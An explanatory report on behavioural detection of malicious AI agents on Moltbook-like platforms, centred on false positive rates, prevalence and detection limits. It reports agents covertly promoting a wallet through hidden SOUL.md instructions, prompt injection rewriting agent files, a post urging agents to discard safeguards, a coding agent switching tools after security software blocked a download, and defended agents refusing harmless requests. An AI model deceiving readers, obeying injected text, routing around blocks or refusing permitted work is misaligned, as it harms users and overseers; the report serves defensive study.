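# Detecting malicious AI agents by behaviour while keeping false positives low

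## Hidden malice in open agent communities, and the two ways a detector errs

An open agent community is a platform or network that AI agents run by many parties can join, and whose operator cannot see the agents' instructions. An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop with tools and stored files, so that it can read, write and act without a person approving each step. Some agents may be malicious, meaning that their instructions, or a corrupted state such as a tampered memory file, direct them to harm or deceive others. Benign agents have no such aim. Detection by behaviour means judging an agent by what it does over time, including its habits and contacts, because each of its messages may be harmless when read alone. Benign agents behave strangely too, so a detector that responds to strangeness will flag some of them by mistake.

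### Moltbook

Much of the public evidence about open agent communities comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Digital Today reported that within days Moltbook adopted new terms of service that make users fully responsible for what their agents do.

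The site is still running. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments from 183,565 accounts up to 31 July 2026. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, so fewer than one in ten registered agents appears as an author in the first paper's collection.

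An owner sets up an agent with a few text files. In OpenClaw, the open-source framework behind most Moltbook agents, SOUL.md describes the agent's character, HEARTBEAT.md wakes it on a schedule and MEMORY.md holds a compressed history. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) points out that SOUL.md sits on the user's own hard drive or virtual machine, while the language model may run on rented hardware anywhere. One owner can run many agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that roughly 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed.

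Some of the "agents" are people. In February, Gal Nagli of Wiz said that nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026). Posters must solve a CAPTCHA, but 10a Labs (2026) found in *When Agents Talk* that people can get past it by hand or with an LLM. This matters less to a moderator than to a researcher who studies machine societies, because a post that steals a password does the same harm whoever wrote it, and the moderator can flag the account without knowing who that was.

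Agents read one another's posts and interact through comments, follows and private messages (*How Agents Represent Humans*, 2026). Reading a post can be dangerous because OpenClaw agents can also open local files, install add-on "skills" from outside sources and execute commands on the host machine. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* applies to them the blogger Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta", meaning access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. A malicious agent can therefore post requests for other agents to hand over credentials, route their traffic through a stranger's proxy or install untrusted code, and 10a Labs found posts of all these kinds. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious harm, in which one agent persuades others to make needless tool calls that their owners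 pay for.

The operator of such a site has more data than outside researchers do. It holds every post, comment and vote with its time and author, and the database that Wiz found exposed also contained owners' email addresses and agents' private conversations. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) merged three collections of Moltbook data and still had only about 58% of the comments counted by the platform, whose total includes items removed as spam or deleted. A public dataset is therefore likely to contain little of the removed material that a moderator most needs to study.

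A platform operator sees only the content an agent generates, not the instructions that govern it, and Al-Lawati and colleagues treat this as the basic condition of the problem. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reports that it is difficult to tell from public traces alone how far an agent's actions come from its own decisions and how far from a user's direct prompting.

### Why content filters miss a harmless-looking agent

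Most moderation starts from content triggers. A content trigger is something in the text, such as a banned phrase or an overt scam, that lets a filter reject a message. The filter may be a word list, a trained classifier or an LLM given the rules, but all of these work only when the offence is in the message.

Fenwick, an invented agent, answers questions in a cryptocurrency community. It gives sound advice, such as telling newcomers to keep their recovery phrase on paper, send a small test payment before a large one and distrust anybody who offers to "verify" their account. When someone asks which wallet to use, Fenwick compares four of them fairly and adds that it has had the least trouble with one called Larch. Larch works as described but charges slightly more than its rivals. Fenwick's owner takes a share of those fees, and the agent's SOUL.md file contains an instruction to steer readers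 to Larch without ever sounding like an advertisement.

A moderator reading Fenwick's messages one at a time could approve them all, because none breaks a rule. The deception consists of an undisclosed interest and heavy repetition. Over three months, Fenwick names Larch in 140 of 400 answers, far more often than other agents do, and a behavioural detector uses this kind of evidence.

A second invented agent, Odile, names Larch in 150 of 400 answers. Odile's owner once lost money through another wallet, moved to Larch and wrote a grateful paragraph about it in the agent's memory file. The file loads each time the agent starts, so Larch also turns up in Odile's answers about tax and hardware. Nobody earns anything from this. Odile names Larch more often than Fenwick does, so any limit on mentions strict enough to catch Fenwick also catches Odile. The two agents differ in a line of instructions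 and a payment, both of which lie outside the platform.

Fenwick closely resembles a kind of agent described in published work. Al-Lawati and colleagues wrote hidden instructions for several kinds of malicious agent, including agents that covertly advertise external wallets in Moltbook's m/crypto community. They call this behaviour subtle promotion, meaning persuasion that is disguised as organic content and steers readers towards something the agent benefits from. They then gave single posts and comments to a moderator model, Qwen3-8B, and asked it for the most likely intent. The model wrongly flagged 3.4% of the benign posts and 7.7% of the benign comments. Their reported scores imply that it caught roughly 59% of the malicious posts and 41% of the malicious comments. The comments are less than half as long as the posts, so they give the model less to judge by. In a further set of communities,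 including m/philosophy and m/politics, it flagged 5.8% of benign posts and 12.6% of benign comments.

Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one may well infer more from the same text. But if a financial interest has left no mark on a fair comparison of wallets, no reader can detect it from that one comparison. Al-Lawati and colleagues respond by having the moderator question the agent.

Real posts on Moltbook show a milder version of the same weakness. An account named EnronEnjoyer published "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", which encouraged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents in the Wild* that the post got past content moderation because it was framed as philosophy, and that it reached a score of 719,000 with 3,457 comments. This case is easier than Fenwick's because the appeal to drop safeguards is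 in the text, where a better filter could find it. Filtering by topic would not help much, because 10a Labs found harmful posts alongside benign ones in ordinary discussions of trading, agent architecture and automation.

### Unusual, harmful and malicious

Behaviour is unusual when few other agents in the community show it, harmful when it damages somebody, and malicious when it serves an aim to harm or deceive. A detector can directly measure how unusual an agent's behaviour is by comparing it with that of the others, and it can sometimes trace harm through its consequences. It can only infer malice, and most errors in this field come from treating unusualness or harm as proof of malice.

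Li, for example, measured how regularly each account posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. An agent that follows its wake-up schedule should score low, and a person who prompts it at whim should raise the score. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% scored above 1.0, the level Li treats as a sign of human influence. Li also lists other explanations for irregular posting, such as the agent's configured personality or trouble with its hosting. Neither these causes nor a person telling an agent to post is malicious, so a moderator who treated irregular timing as a sign of malice would wrongly flag more than half of these accounts.

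Breaking a site's rules is different from malice. Lewis describes Tom, an agent that Wikipedia blocked from editing after editors asked whether a human was behind it. According to a blog post in the agent's name, its edits cited verifiable sources. If they did, the block isn't evidence that anyone meant to deceive readers, though it may still be right, because a site can have good reasons to keep bots out.

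Harm without malice is common enough that moderators need to consider it separately. An agent with benign instructions might ask for help with a failed connection and paste its whole log into a public thread, including the secret key to its owner's paid account. Zhang and colleagues searched nine days of Moltbook posts and comments and found 572 strings that matched the format of such keys, though a matching format does not prove that a key worked. They count these as part of what they call involuntary information leakage. They also describe a post by an account named CircuitDreamer about a flaw in the site's voting system. The post included working code to exploit the flaw, so it was both a bug report and an attack tutorial. A moderator could not tell from the post whether its author intended the damage it plainly made possible.

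Under the definitions used here, the agent that leaked its owner's key is benign, so flagging it as malicious is a false positive, even though the operator should delete the post at once. The distinction matters because a warning helps an owner whose agent leaks keys but would show Fenwick's owner what to disguise next.

Conversely, an agent can become malicious even though its owner has done nothing wrong. Lewis notes that prompt injection, which is text written so that a model takes it for a command, can steer an agent with permission to edit its own files into rewriting SOUL.md. The new instructions could then direct the agent to deceive others.

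### The four outcomes of a flag

A flag is a detector's classification of an agent, or one of its posts, as malicious. Suppose a community has 100 agents, 10 of them malicious, and a detector flags 17 agents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Benign | 9 (false positives) | 81 (true negatives) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

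The detector errs in two ways here. It misses two malicious agents and flags nine benign ones. Five quantities describe its position:

- The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- The detection rate, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious cases that it flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 8 of 17, or 47%.
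- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are malicious: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The threshold is the score above which the detector flags. It does not appear in the table, but it determines the numbers in it.

The false positive rate is the share of benign agents that are flagged, which people often confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In this community the false positive rate is 10%, but 9 of the 17 flags, or 53%, are wrong. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The detector classifies 89 of the 100 agents correctly, but a program that never flagged any agent would classify 90 correctly.

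Most detectors give each agent a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which agents are flagged. Suppose a higher threshold flags 5 malicious agents and 1 benign agent. The false positive rate falls from 10% to 1.1% and precision rises to 83%, but the detection rate drops to 50%. Moving the threshold reduces one error at the expense of the other. Only evidence that further separates the scores of malicious and benign agents can reduce both.

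Al-Lawati and colleagues hold that flagging a benign agent is worse than missing a malicious one. This is reasonable if a flag leads to suspension and the missed agent only promotes a wallet, but less obvious if a flag only sends the case to a human reviewer and the missed agent is collecting passwords.

The table also assumes a list of which agents are malicious, which no operator has. 10a Labs cautions that its classifier's labels reflect a model's assessment of risk, not verified intent, and estimates of prevalence on Moltbook vary with what each study counts as malicious.

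### The order of the work

Anyone building a detector first decides how many false flags are tolerable, given how a flag affects an agent's owner and how many cases reviewers can check. This decision matters more on a large platform. If nearly all of the 183,565 accounts that have written on Moltbook were benign, a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 1,800 accounts.

A collection of benign test cases comes next, because a false positive rate can only be measured on agents that someone has independently confirmed to be benign, for instance by running them or inspecting their instructions. The collection has to include agents like Odile, because if it holds only conventional agents, the measured rate will be lower than the one the community experiences.

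The builder then chooses the evidence, which can be the messages, the pattern of an agent's contacts and timing, its answers to a moderator's questions or, if the operator also has access to the model, the numerical activity inside it. The builder scores a set of benign cases, known as the calibration set, on that evidence and sets the threshold so that the share scoring above it matches the false positive rate chosen at the start. The builder then tests whether that rate holds on separate benign cases. The operator acts on a flag only after this test, with a response that fits the chance that the flag is wrong. For both Fenwick and Odile, the operator might ask the owner about any financial tie to Larch before anyone suspends an account.

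## Deciding how many false flags a community can bear

When few agents are malicious, a false positive rate of 9% makes most flags wrong, because 9% of a large benign majority can easily outnumber all the malicious agents. The false positive rate an operator can accept therefore depends on how rare malicious agents are, how often the detector checks each agent and how much harm each kind of error does.

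### Precision and prevalence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a detector's precision from three quantities:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all agents that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign and flagged, so it covers all flagged agents.

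If 1% of a community's 10,000 agents are malicious, a detector with a detection rate of 67.2% and a false positive rate of 9.1% would flag about 67 of the 100 malicious agents and about 901 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only 67 of the 968 flags would be correct, a precision of 7%. Al-Lawati and colleagues measured these rates for Bot-Mod, their method of questioning agents. They judged single posts and comments, whereas this example treats each agent as one case.

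The same two rates give a much higher precision, 85%, on the test data that produced them, because about 43% of the items in that test were malicious. A buyer who saw only the test result could expect six in seven flags to be right, and then find that thirteen in fourteen were wrong in use.

Catching more malicious agents would improve precision only a little. With perfect detection, the community's operator would have 100 correct flags against the same 901 false ones, and precision would rise only to 10%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 13%. The false positive rate has to fall to about 0.68% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.075%, or seven or eight of the 9,900 benign agents, for nine in ten to be correct.

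Even these targets are lenient, because they assume the detection rate stays at 67.2% when the operator raises the threshold. If the detection rate fell to 30%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.30% for half the flags to be right.

### Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' theorem to software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how common the condition is.

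Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be true. With the same false alarm rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are true. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection.

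Axelsson groups each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day. A security officer could in theory investigate them all, but Axelsson expects that an officer who almost never finds an intrusion will stop looking. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

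Axelsson also compared the requirement with published test results. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting it. Those that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. This result is discouraging for behavioural detection, although the tests were few and the detectors are now old.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 does not apply directly to an agent community, because it depends on an assumed number of intrusions and on treating ten log records as one case. A malicious agent may leave months of posts, which a detector can judge together. Axelsson accepts a similar point about intruders who use stolen accounts, since they may affect far more than ten records. An operator can still repeat the method with the community's own numbers.

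### Repeated checks and earlier filters

In the 10,000-agent example, each agent is checked once, but a real moderator checks agents repeatedly. Bot-Mod, for instance, examines each post that clears a content filter, so an active agent risks another false flag with each such post.

If the checks are independent, the chance that a benign agent passes all ten without a flag is 0.909 to the tenth power, or about 39%. The other 61%, nearly 6,100 benign agents in the example, receive at least one flag. The ten checks would also flag practically all 100 malicious agents, but if one flag is enough to classify an agent as malicious, precision falls to 1.6%.

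An agent could plausibly face ten checks. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1,312,238 Moltbook posts by 120,811 authors over 40 days, an average of almost eleven each. The posts were very unequally distributed, so if each post were checked, the most active agents would face many more checks than the average and the typical agent fewer.

Checks on the same agent are seldom independent. The same wallet comes up in Odile's memory file every week, so a detector that flags Odile once will probably do so again. This correlation keeps the share of benign agents with at least one flag below 61%, but it concentrates the errors on the same unusual agents. It also makes later checks less likely to catch what the first one missed, because Fenwick's disguise stays the same too. Statistical methods can limit the build-up of false flags, usually by requiring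 stronger evidence as the number of checks grows.

A content filter placed before the detector can lower the detector's precision. Suppose the filter removes 60 of the 100 malicious agents, all of them obvious cases, and no benign ones. That leaves 40 malicious agents among 9,940, a prevalence of 0.4%. At the same error rates, the detector makes 27 correct flags and 901 false ones, so its precision drops from 7% to 3%. For half its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.27%.

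The filter is still worth having because the two stages together catch 87 malicious agents instead of 67. But the operator has to use the prevalence among the agents that reach the detector, and the malicious agents that get past the filter are likely to be harder to detect.

Prevalence rises when an earlier step selects suspicious agents instead of removing obvious offenders. If members report 500 agents and 50 of them are malicious, a detector with the same error rates has a precision of 45% on that group. This assumes that the detector flags reported benign agents no more often than other benign agents, which is doubtful if members report the strange ones.

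### Estimates of prevalence on Moltbook

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and an operator might be tempted to replace it with figures from studies of Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful and 1.48% as malicious, a category that covers scams, credential theft and other technical exploitation. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 27.6% of about 2.49 million posts and comments as unsafe and 7.2% as malicious.

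The two studies used different methods as well as different data. 10a Labs had an LLM classify the posts, and a security specialist then reviewed those it had marked as malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues started from 44,376 posts labelled by people and gave every other item the label of the group of posts it most resembled. Their method marked 48.46% of items about economics as malicious, compared with 0.25% of those expressing abstract viewpoints. Moltbook has many financial scams, but a method based on resemblance may also mark harmless posts as malicious because they use the same vocabulary.

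Neither figure is a share of agents. *When Agents Talk* describes two spam campaigns in which a pair of accounts, probably under one operator, produced 7,179 posts, so 0.005% of the accounts in the study produced about 3% of its posts. Among the malicious posts, two accounts wrote around 200 advertising a trading-signal scam, while 112 accounts wrote about 112 containing cryptocurrency scam links. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar concentration, with ten of 30,528 authors producing 20.5% of the unsafe items.

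*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that it is uncertain who or what is behind each account, so a count of malicious accounts would not settle the matter either.

A more basic problem is that both studies label text, so Fenwick's fair comparisons of wallets would count as safe, however many agents like Fenwick there were. The labels can also overcount malice, because Zerhoudi and colleagues class privacy leaks as malicious, though these may be accidental. The published figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on hidden malice.

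An operator can still do the calculation for a range of possible shares of malicious agents. This table shows the results, with the detection rate held at 67.2%.

| Prevalence | Precision at a 9.1% false positive rate | False positive rate for half the flags to be right | False positive rate for nine in ten to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.68% | 0.075% |
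| 1.48% (malicious posts in *When Agents Talk*) | 10% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 7.2% (malicious items in Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 36% | 5.2% | 0.58% |

Even at the highest of these values, nearly two flags in three would be wrong at a false positive rate of 9.1%.

### Weighing a false flag against a miss

How often a flag has to be right depends on what follows from it. Suppose the evidence gives an agent a probability *p* of being malicious. A flag does harm if the agent is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false flag. Leaving the agent alone does harm if it is malicious, at an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

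*p* > cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator does not have to express either in money.

Suppose a flag leads to suspension, and the suspected offence is quietly promoting a wallet. If the operator considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed promoter, it should flag an agent only when the agent is at least 90% likely to be malicious. Now suppose a flag leads to a ten-minute review by a person, and the suspected offence is collecting passwords. If a miss is nineteen times as bad as an unnecessary review, a probability of 5% is enough. An agent that is 30% likely to be malicious would therefore be flagged in the second case but not the first.

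The rule applies to each agent, including the least suspicious one that the detector flags. A precision of 90% is an average over all flags, so some flagged agents may be far less than 90% likely to be malicious.

A detector's probability estimates also need to reflect the share of malicious agents in the community. Bot-Mod flags an agent when its estimated probability of malice reaches 50%, which is the right cut-off if wrongly flagging a harmless agent does as much harm as missing a malicious one. Al-Lawati and colleagues adjusted these estimates on training data in which 37% of items were malicious. If an estimate of 50% is accurate for that mixture, the same evidence implies a probability of just under 2% in a community where only 1% of agents are malicious.

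Al-Lawati and colleagues treat a false flag as a more serious error than a missed malicious agent, and there are good reasons to do so. A wrongful suspension punishes an innocent owner and can halt a task that other agents share. A malicious agent that escapes detection will often leave more evidence later. False flags also cause misses if reviewers begin to ignore the alarm, as Axelsson expects.

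### Harm that spreads from a missed agent

The argument for the opposite view is that a missed agent may infect others. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) simulated 128 agents that converse in random pairs and store the images they receive. Four of them started with an image that an attacker had altered so that agents would keep retrieving it and produce harmful output. When an infected agent asks its partner a question, it passes the image on. Without a defence, around 60% of the agents were infected by round 8, and all of them by round 24.

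If a miss has consequences on that scale, the harm it causes includes the harm done by every agent infected later, so the cost rule justifies flagging an agent on weak evidence. However, the simulation favours the attacker. All its agents run the same model, which helps the image spread, and every agent has to talk to another in every round. Moltbook agents can ignore one another and run on different models. *When Agents Talk* documents the malicious instructions they are exposed to but does not measure how many agents followed them.

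Stopping an infection from spreading may not require a detector that catches every infected agent. In the model that Ma and colleagues use, while few agents are infected, the infection grows only if the chance of passing it on at a meeting is more than twice the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round. Even if every such meeting transmitted the image, a detector that found and cleaned more than half the infected agents in each round would make the outbreak shrink. But this would require a check in every round, so false flags would again accumulate.

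Their own detector caught 95.56% of infected agents in one test and flagged 6.67% of benign ones. The published precision of 86% fits a test in which 30% of agents were infected, although the text gives 70%. If only 1% were infected, precision would be about 13%. That may be acceptable here because a flag leads to the removal of suspect images, not of the agent. A wrongly flagged agent might lose some harmless images, which is much less serious than being suspended.

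### Security and cooperation

Operators can also try to make the agents more suspicious, so that a malicious message has less effect. This moves the problem of false positives from the moderator to the agents, which may refuse harmless requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured both effects.

Their first experiment simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. After the agents began an ordinary research task, the experimenters sent one of them a malicious instruction designed to cause an explosion. A run counted as a failure if an agent executed code that would start the dangerous reaction. They tested five OpenAI models, with 36 runs for each combination of model and defence.

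They compared four defences with having no defence. Passive safety instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages, while active ones also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of an earlier malicious request. In the passive version the agent remembered refusing, and in the active version it also remembered warning its colleagues.

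A second experiment tested whether the defended agents would still cooperate. The experimenters took 30 agents with realistic message histories and gave them six requests that were odd but harmless. GPT-4o judged whether each agent complied. The averages over the five models were:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
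| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Passive instructions prevented roughly one explosion in every ten runs, but agents' refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 13% to 48%. The trade-off was starkest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, it had no explosions in 36 runs, compared with seven without a defence, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%.

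Added security does not always reduce cooperation. On average, the active vaccine prevented more explosions than either kind of instruction and left cooperation unchanged. Results varied by model, and safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less secure and less cooperative.

These models are old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Peigné and colleagues point out that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. The design is still useful to an operator, because testing only the attacks would have made the safety instructions look like a success.

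### Turning the costs into a limit

An operator can work backwards from the consequences of a flag to an acceptable false positive rate. Suppose the operator checks the community of 10,000 agents every week, 1% of them are malicious, and the check catches 67.2% of those. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a week, the first week's 67 correct flags leave room for 33 false ones. With 9,900 benign agents, that allows a false positive rate of at most 0.33%.

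If every flag led straight to suspension, the operator might require nine in ten to be right, and the limit would drop to 0.075%. The limit would be lower still if the operator promised owners that fewer than 1% of benign agents would be flagged in a year. Assuming independent checks, each weekly check could then flag no more than about 0.019% of benign agents, or two agents a week.

The detector has to meet the lowest limit that applies. If it can do so only by missing nearly every malicious agent, the operator can check less often, look for better evidence or give flags milder consequences.

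## Why benign agents look malicious

Benign agents often behave like malicious ones for ordinary reasons, which prevents a detector from having a very low false positive rate. Sometimes a benign and a malicious agent behave identically, and then raising the threshold cannot separate them because they get the same score.

### Innocent causes of suspicious behaviour

Many of the best-documented cases of benign agents looking malicious involve coding agents, which companies use to write and test programs on employees' office computers. Security software has come to rely on signs of suspicious behaviour because attackers now often use valid passwords and trusted tools. According to The Hacker News (2026), 82% of the security firm CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware. Coding agents use many of the same tools as these attackers, but for legitimate work.

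Some behaviour looks suspicious because the task is rare. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes how the AI code editor Cursor copied the memory of a running process, probably while debugging a program. Attackers use the same technique to steal passwords, and few ordinary programs have reason to use it.

Detection rules can become unreliable when new models appear. More than five years ago, the security company Sophos wrote a rule to catch commands that attackers had disguised with an unusual text format. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of one week in June 2026, reports that coding agents now write commands in a similar format and trigger the rule. On a forum, an agent's wording and habits could change overnight if its owner switches it to another model. A detector that compares each agent with its own past behaviour might mistake the change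 for a hijacking.

Benign agents can also look malicious when the setting is unfamiliar to the detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that ProtectAI v2, a prompt-injection detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in one set of simulated agent tasks.

Agents may also act together for innocent reasons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports data from the security company Cequence on one stream of traffic to a telecom carrier's website. The traffic reached 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day and appeared to come from ordinary desktop browsers. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but this traffic switched almost entirely within 48 hours, probably because one company was updating a fleet of browsers for its consumer agent. The agents were reviewing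 bills and adding devices to shopping carts, and Cequence classified more than 270,000 of their transactions as automated but not malicious. Yet the traffic showed two signs that moderators often look for, synchrony and a false appearance.

A benign agent can make a dangerous mistake. Fishbein describes an agent that needed a single access token on a Mac. To get it, the agent copied every stored password and key into a temporary file, which briefly exposed them all.

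Ordinary automation can follow the same steps as an attack. Sophos recorded OpenAI's coding agent Codex trying to download an installer from the official Python website. Security software blocked the download, so the agent tried variations of the command and then switched to another Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Attackers often misuse both tools. Changing tools after a failure used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, Sophos notes, but benign agents now do it routinely.

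### Alerts caused by coding agents

Fishbein examined how common such alerts are, using about 16.9 million alerts seen by Intezer, a company whose software sorts alerts for security teams. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, concerned AI tools, and their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein sorted them into three categories:

- Noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before such agents existed, made up 94.1%.
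- Genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off, made up 5.8%.
- Real attacks made up 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts.

No company's own agent carried out any of the confirmed attacks. The live attack that Fishbein describes was a phishing campaign that used AI companies' names as bait.

The 94.1% is a share of alerts, not a false positive rate, which Fishbein does not report. If each alert meant that the agent was malicious, the 5.8% would be wrong too, because a careless agent is still benign.

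A few rules can cause many of the false alerts. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all critical alerts, because a developer's agent was using a standard Windows program while setting up its working environment. But exempting coding agents from every rule would also hide an attacker who had taken control of one. Sophos therefore recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others unchanged, such as those against decrypting a browser's stored passwords.

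### Behavioural twins

Better detection rules cannot help if the benign and malicious cases behave identically. A behavioural twin is a benign agent or program whose observable behaviour is the same as the detection target's. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this idea to explain why behaviour alone is not enough to find AI agents on company computers.

Evidence about a program can be divided into behaviour and identity. Behaviour includes the processes the program starts and the timing of its connections. Identity includes its product name and the address of the service it contacts. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same verdict to two programs that behave identically. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program.

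To test this, Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents. Most kept an encrypted connection to a real AI service and repeatedly sent harmless commands to a shell, the program that passes instructions to the operating system. The agents used invalid access keys, so no model answered them. The test also included three AI components that were not complete agents, such as a program that contacted a model but had no tools.

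Three of the nine benign workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted a non-AI service, such as a catalogue of software packages. Five were ordinary developer tasks, and the last was a loop of routine commands that had inherited a setting normally used to direct programs to an AI service.

Canale and Soulis ran each case five times on one Windows laptop and compared four detectors. The first looked for the names of known AI programs. Two others used only behaviour. The narrower one flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts) that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell, and the broader one flagged any program that met the same conditions. The fourth, Agent Detector, combined such behaviour with the identity of the remote service and other traces, such as configuration settings. The table shows the result that occurred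 in most runs with ordinary user rights.

| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | All benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of interpreters | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged every benign twin. Their fourth false positive was a routine software package installation, which also downloads data and runs commands. On the laptop itself, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. Agent Detector found all three AI components, while each behavioural rule found one.

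Agent Detector's perfect score partly reflects how it was tested. An earlier version wrongly flagged the loop of routine commands, and another missed the agents whose AI provider shared its network addresses with unrelated websites. Canale and Soulis fixed both faults and reran the same cases. They also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while the computer still had a record of which service it had looked up. When they scanned an intermittent agent at 40 random moments, they found it only 15 times. Even if the nine benign workloads were a random sample, nine correct results would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about one in three.

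Detection that relies on identity can also miss agents. Agent Detector missed one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, while both behavioural rules flagged it.

The twins are a worst case for simple rules. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a real agent may differ from other automation in finer details, such as how a model's reply arrives piece by piece or how soon a command follows it. They did not test a detector that used these details.

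They were also looking for unsanctioned agents, which a company has not approved, rather than malicious ones. For their purpose, knowing the remote service is almost enough, because a program that contacts a language model and runs commands is very probably an agent. But the service is little evidence of malice, since Fenwick and Odile could both use the same model from the same provider. The absence of false positives therefore does not carry over to an open agent community, though the argument about twins still applies there. If another owner likes Larch and tells an agent to recommend it, that agent could write the same answers as Fenwick. Only a fact from outside those answers, such as the payment to Fenwick's owner, would distinguish the two.

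Such a fact has to be hard to fake. Pogorelec also describes 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a popular AI agent, all of which were attempts to log in with stolen passwords. A detector that relied on the name would have let them through.

### The limit on separating overlapping groups

Most malicious agents do not behave exactly like a benign agent, so in practice detection depends on how much the behaviour of the two groups overlaps. Total variation distance measures this by comparing the probability that a malicious agent's behaviour falls in a given set with the probability that a benign agent's does. The distance is the largest difference between these probabilities for any set of behaviours. It is 0 if the two groups behave identically and 1 if they have no behaviour in common.

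A detector with a fixed threshold flags a certain set of behaviours. Its detection rate is the probability that a malicious agent falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a benign agent. The difference between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the largest possible difference:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

If the total variation distance between malicious and benign behaviour is 0.3, a detector that catches 80% of malicious agents must flag at least 50% of benign ones. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied this limit to detectors of machine-written text and constructed a case in which a detector reaches it exactly, so no stricter general limit is possible.

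The benign group is usually a mixture, and a few twins within it can set a limit of their own. Suppose 5% of benign agents behave exactly like the malicious group. A detector that catches 80% of malicious agents must also flag 80% of these twins. Even if it never flags any other benign agent, its false positive rate is at least

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%

The inequality for the whole groups would not show this, because the other 95% of benign agents may behave quite differently. The distance between the whole groups could then be as high as 0.95, and the inequality would allow a false positive rate of zero.

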